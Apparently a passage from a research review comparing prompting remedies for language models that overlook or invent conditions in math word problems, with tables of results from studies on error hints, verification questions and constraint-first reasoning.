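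Google's Gemini Pro accounted for about three-quarters of the gain in the comparison without examples. The other five models improved by an average of only 4 points. Without the hint, Gemini accepted most of the faulty solutions, and the hint revealed that they contained an error. On MathQA problems with a planted hallucination, Gemini detected 10% of the errors without the hint and 99% with it. The study had no control prompt that mentioned an error without naming its type, so its results don't show how much naming the type contributed.

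The table gives the share of planted errors that four models corrected on MathQA, with no worked examples. Each figure covers 100 solutions.

| Model | Missing step, no hint | Missing step, type named | Hallucination, no hint | Hallucination, type named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 74% | 92% | 95% |
| GLM-4 | 58% | 56% | 79% | 77% |
| Gemini Pro | 6% | 47% | 9% | 87% |

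Only Gemini corrected more missing steps after the hint. GPT-3.5 noticed 74% of the missing steps with the hint, up from 39% without it, but corrected slightly fewer.

Averaged over these four models, the hint raised corrections by 24 points for hallucinations and 7 points for missing steps. The average gains were nearly the same with worked examples, although the individual models behaved differently. For instance, when given worked examples, GPT-3.5 corrected 41% of the missing steps with the hint and 12% without it.

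A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can often fix an invented fact by deleting it but has to work out a missing step. But a missing step in this dataset may be only a gap in the working, so the result doesn't show how models respond to hints about overlooked conditions.

### Warnings before the model starts

The hints barely helped the weakest models. LLaMA-2-7B corrected 6.7% of the errors on GSM8K without a hint and 7.1% with one. Yoshida and colleagues infer from such results that an error label may give a weak model too little guidance, so they turned common errors into questions. Their prompt, published in September 2026, tells a model to consider five points at each step:

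- whether it has extracted all the conditions in the text
- whether it has introduced assumptions that the problem doesn't state
- whether it has verified the prerequisites of its theorems and formulas
- whether the solution satisfies all the conditions and prerequisites
- whether each operation is clear and valid

The question about extraction targets ignored conditions. The question about assumptions covers invented and misinterpreted conditions, and also theorems that don't apply.

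Yoshida and colleagues compared this prompt with a standard one, a general request to pay attention, and a coarse version with two questions. The two questions were whether each step was logically valid and whether the model had understood the problem and its conditions. The table gives the mean number of wrong answers to 4,300 MATH problems over ten runs.

| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | gemma-2-27b |
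|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,110.9 | 691.7 | 2,058.1 |
| Pay attention | 1,104.8 | 596.2 | 2,067.7 |
| Two coarse questions | 1,102.0 | 473.8 | 2,067.0 |
| Five specific questions | 1,078.5 | 442.5 | 2,021.6 |

The specific questions gave the fewest wrong answers for every model, and all the differences were statistically significant. They improved accuracy over the standard prompt by less than one percentage point for Llama and gemma and by almost six points for Qwen, but the two coarse questions had already achieved 87% of Qwen's improvement. Qwen's number of wrong answers with the standard prompt also varied unusually widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 72, compared with 9 for the specific questions.

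The egg problem is one example of success. With the standard prompt, Llama never used the minimum of 200 eggs. With the five questions, it first restated the minimum, then got 157, identified it as too small and added 156 to reach 313. Yoshida and colleagues credit the question about extracting conditions. The question about satisfying all the conditions could also have prompted the final check, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two questions.

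The totals also don't show which errors the new prompt prevented. Its five questions address eight classes of error at once, and the researchers didn't classify the errors that remained, because of the cost of annotation. Preventing fewer than half of the ignored and invented conditions in their original count would be enough to explain Llama's improvement, and so would preventing about half of the misapplied theorems.

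Some of the improvement may come from the new prompt changing how the model writes its answers, rather than from better reasoning. The program in this experiment required an exact match with the answer key, so it marked correct answers in a different form as wrong. Llama's standard result corresponds to an error rate of about 26%, compared with about 12% in the earlier hand analysis, which excluded unfinished solutions and equivalent answers. The settings also differed, but many of the "wrong" answers in the prompt experiment were probably correct answers in another form.

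### Listing the constraints first

A narrower remedy targets conditions that a solver might overlook. In *Constraint-First Reasoning*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (August 2026) had models list a problem's constraints before solving it, then check their work against the list. They used this procedure only when a simple text search found cues such as remainders, bounds or divisibility.

Average accuracy on AIME and CMIMC competition problems rose for all four models in the main test. The gains ranged from 2.9 points for the small JustRL-1.5B to 8.5 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On OlympiadBench, where answers come in many forms, DeepSeek gained only half a point.

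Ma and colleagues also read the AIME solutions that the procedure had corrected for Qwen3.5-9B. Most of the original solutions had reached a plausible result but did not meet a requirement for the answer. For example, a problem might ask for the remainder when a number is divided by 1,000. A solver who finds that the number is 2,016 and gives that as the answer has overlooked the requirement, since the remainder is 16. These corrections are good evidence that the procedure can help with one form of overlooking, although the requirement is part of the question rather than the facts of a story.

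Other prompts achieved much of the same gain without the full procedure. These are DeepSeek's average scores over three years of AIME problems:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step solution | 85.0% |
| Reminder about constraints on the final answer | 88.3% |
| Constraint-first procedure on every problem | 89.6% |
| List of constraints, then solution | 90.0% |
| Longer reasoning, with no special procedure | 90.9% |
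| Constraint-first procedure where the search finds cues | 93.3% |

Reasoning for longer accounted for 5.9 of the 8.3 points between the first and last rows. The search selected 83 of the 90 problems, so the two constraint-first rows differ in their treatment of only 7. The choice of problems could explain the gap between those rows only if ordinary solutions succeeded where the procedure failed on about half of those 7. Chance more likely explains much of the gap, so the procedure's lead over longer reasoning is also uncertain.

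### Remedies that cause other errors

A list of constraints can contain invented ones. In a manual check, Ma and colleagues found hallucination rates between 13.9% and 17.8% at the extraction stage, depending on the model. The stronger models seem to have dropped most of the bad constraints before solving, since 97.5% of those DeepSeek carried forward were valid, compared with 73.9% for JustRL-1.5B. The researchers warn that a wrong list can lead the rest of the solution toward invalid answers.

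With the procedure, Qwen3.5-9B did better on 22 of the 90 AIME problems and worse on 9. One would expect some losses if the lists were imperfect, but Ma and colleagues don't trace these 9 to particular constraints, so invented conditions are only one possible cause.

A remedy for unsupported premises can also fail. Madiraju had Gemma-4-E2B begin each response with a label showing whether it would answer the question, ask for information or reject the question. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory problems that the model correctly labeled for rejection fell from 30% to 5%.

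Madiraju tried only one such prompt on one small model, so this doesn't show that warnings in general are harmful. When Qiu and colleagues warned small Qwen models that information might be missing, the models got much better at detecting incomplete problems. One difference is that Gemma had to choose a label before writing any steps, possibly before it had worked out what the problem required. Neither experiment tests whether this explains the different results.

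### Whether the two errors need different remedies

None of these studies shows that overlooking and hallucination need different remedies. Xue and colleagues come closest in design, because they send a separate message for each kind of error. But both messages contain the full list of real conditions and the same instruction to consider them all. The researchers don't report how many errors of each kind the messages repaired, and they never tried the message for one kind on a solution with the other.

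Li, Wang and colleagues report corrections by error type, and naming the type helped more with hallucinations than with missing steps. But their hints also revealed that an error existed, and not all of their missing steps are missing conditions. Yoshida and colleagues ask about overlooked and invented conditions in one prompt, and the constraint-first study doesn't report separate results for the two.

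There is still good reason to expect omissions and inventions to need different remedies in the clearest cases. Searching ChatGPT's solution for unsupported claims won't restore Mary's 18 new plants if it left them out, and checking that it used all four required conditions won't remove the 5 wilted plants if it added them. For a substitution such as Lana's stacks of 5, a reminder of the true number can correct both the omission and the invention. Since substitutions may be common, a combined message could work well for many solutions even if separate messages work better for the rest.

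Researchers could test whether naming the error helps by giving a model one of three messages after each kind of faulty solution: "wrong", the correct label for the error, or the label for the other error. For Mary's plants, the labels would be "you left out a stated condition" and "you used an unsupported condition", with no numbers that reveal the correction. If the correct label worked no better than the other one, the benefit would come from prompting another attempt. If it worked better for both errors, the distinction would be useful for correcting errors as well as describing them.

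Separate counts would also help in judging a combined remedy. If a prompt prevents 40 wrong answers caused by overlooked conditions but introduces 15 caused by invented ones, a study that counts only wrong answers will report an improvement of 25. It will miss the 15 new errors, which a different wording might have avoided.
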